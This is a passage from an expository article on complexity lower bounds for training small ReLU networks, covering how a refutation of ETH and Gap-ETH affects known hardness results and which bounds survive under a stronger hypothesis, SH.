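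If someone refutes SH as well, Brunner and colleagues suggest assuming instead that satisfiability needs time of about $2^{L^\beta}$ for some smaller constant $\beta$. With $c$ close to 1, the derivation then still excludes running times of $n^{O(d^a)}$ for every $a<\beta$. For instance, if $\beta$ were $\tfrac12$, training in $n^{d^{0.49}}$ steps would be impossible.

### Other training bounds under SH

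SH also strengthens some of the plain NP-hardness results. P ≠ NP does not rule out an algorithm that fits two ReLUs to realizable data in $2^{\sqrt d}\cdot n$ steps, but SH does. The hardness proof is a reduction from hypergraph colouring. With two colours and three vertices per hyperedge, this problem is positive not-all-equal 3-SAT, and Brunner and colleagues note that a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ becomes an instance of size $O(s)$. The data then also has dimension $O(s)$, so SH excludes running times of $2^{O(d^{1-\varepsilon})}\,\mathrm{poly}(n)$, and the dependence on dimension must be almost exponential. The same is true of Blum and Rivest's network of threshold units, whose hardness proof starts from the same problem.

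For data in the plane, the quantity that grows is the number of hidden units. Froese and Hertrich's stripes encode a formula with $4(m+v)$ ReLUs, and the version of 3-SAT they start from also has a reduction of linear size. The bounds that follow are again inferences from the published reductions:

| Training problem | Running time excluded by SH | Exact enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| one ReLU, noisy data | $n^{O(d^{1-\varepsilon})}$ | about $n^d$ |
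| two ReLUs, perfect fit | $2^{O(d^{1-\varepsilon})}\,\mathrm{poly}(n)$ | about $n^{2d}$ |
| $k$ ReLUs, perfect fit in the plane | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}\,\mathrm{poly}(n)$ | about $2^k n^{2k}$ |

In the first and third rows, enumeration is close to the best that SH allows. The planar instances have at most ten data points per ReLU, so enumeration takes $2^{O(k\log k)}$ steps on them. In the second row, the gap between enumeration and the lower bound is wide, because the excluded running times do not have $d$ in the exponent of $n$. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes $2^d\cdot n$ steps, and whether fitting two ReLUs is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ is an open question.

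### Bounds on the accuracy

Two lower bounds for approximate training depended on assumptions that have now been refuted. The permitted error is again $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the constant in SH.

Assuming Gap-ETH, Goel and colleagues ruled out running times of $2^{o(1/\varepsilon)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$ for training two or more ReLUs on realizable data. The refutation of ETH also refuted Gap-ETH, so both this bound and the online-learning bound by Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel rest on a false assumption.

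SH offers a good substitute. A theorem by Irit Dinur turns any 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into one with $s$ times a power of $\log s$ clauses. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one, and otherwise every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses. The logarithmic factor was too large to derive Gap-ETH from ETH, but it makes no difference to a hypothesis about fixed powers. Brunner and colleagues conclude that, under SH, no algorithm can tell the two kinds of formula apart in time $2^{m^{1-\delta}}$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. Starting the reduction of Goel and colleagues from these formulas should exclude training in time

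$$2^{O((1/\varepsilon)^{1-\delta})}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$$

for every constant $\delta>0$. This too is an inference. It would still nearly match their algorithm, whose exponent for a fixed number of units is $1/\varepsilon$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The bound that excluded running times of $2^{o(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$ for training one ReLU on noisy data relied on the densest-subgraph hypothesis of Goel and colleagues. The hypothesis concerns graphs with $N$ vertices and $O(N)$ edges, for which the problem can be encoded as a 3-SAT formula with $O(N)$ variables. One variable for each vertex records whether it is chosen, and one for each edge records whether both its ends are. A circuit with $O(N)$ gates counts the chosen vertices and edges, and each gate adds one variable and a few short clauses. The new algorithms therefore find the exact answer in time $2^{o(N)}$,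 so the hypothesis is false and no longer supports the bound.

SH does not restore this bound so easily. Brunner and colleagues derive a result about dense subgraphs, based on work by Pasin Manurangsi, but it excludes only polynomial-time approximation. The training bound needs a lower bound of almost $2^N$ on the running time for graphs with few edges. One could instead assume that a constant-factor approximation on such graphs takes more than $2^{N^{1-\delta}}$ steps for every $\delta>0$. The reduction would then exclude training in time $2^{O((1/\varepsilon^2)^{1-\delta})}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$. That assumption would also imply the separation between proper and improper learning of a ReLU.

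The refutation does not by itself contradict the cryptographic assumptions behind the results on random inputs.

### Whether training has become faster

A faster 3-SAT algorithm speeds up another problem only if that problem can be written as a formula with few enough variables. The reductions that prove hardness don't help, because they translate 3-SAT into the other problem. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a suitable encoding for cluster editing, which asks for a small number of edge changes that turn a graph into separate cliques. ETH had implied that no algorithm for this problem has a running time subexponential in the number of changes. The paper's formulas have size proportional to that number, so the refutation of ETH leads to such an algorithm.

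A logarithmic factor is enough to spoil the effect. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes several graph problems whose natural encodings use about $N\log N$ variables for $N$ vertices. The exponent of the new algorithms is then of order

$$\frac{N\log N\cdot\log\log N}{\sqrt{\log N}}=N\sqrt{\log N}\,\log\log N ,$$

which is more than the $N$ of an exhaustive search.

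A direct encoding works much worse for training. The formula has to calculate the unit's weighted sum of $d$ terms at each of the $n$ data points, so it needs at least $nd$ variables. For 1000 points in 20 dimensions, that is 20,000 variables, without counting the digits of the weights. Enumeration takes about $n^d\approx2^{199}$ steps, as many as an exhaustive search over only 199 variables. The disadvantage grows with the size of the data set, because $nd$ increases much faster than $d\log n$.

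None of these papers on the refutation's consequences reports a faster training algorithm. A more compact encoding might still exist, at least for special kinds of data. But it would improve only the asymptotic running time, because OpenAI's algorithm performs exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.
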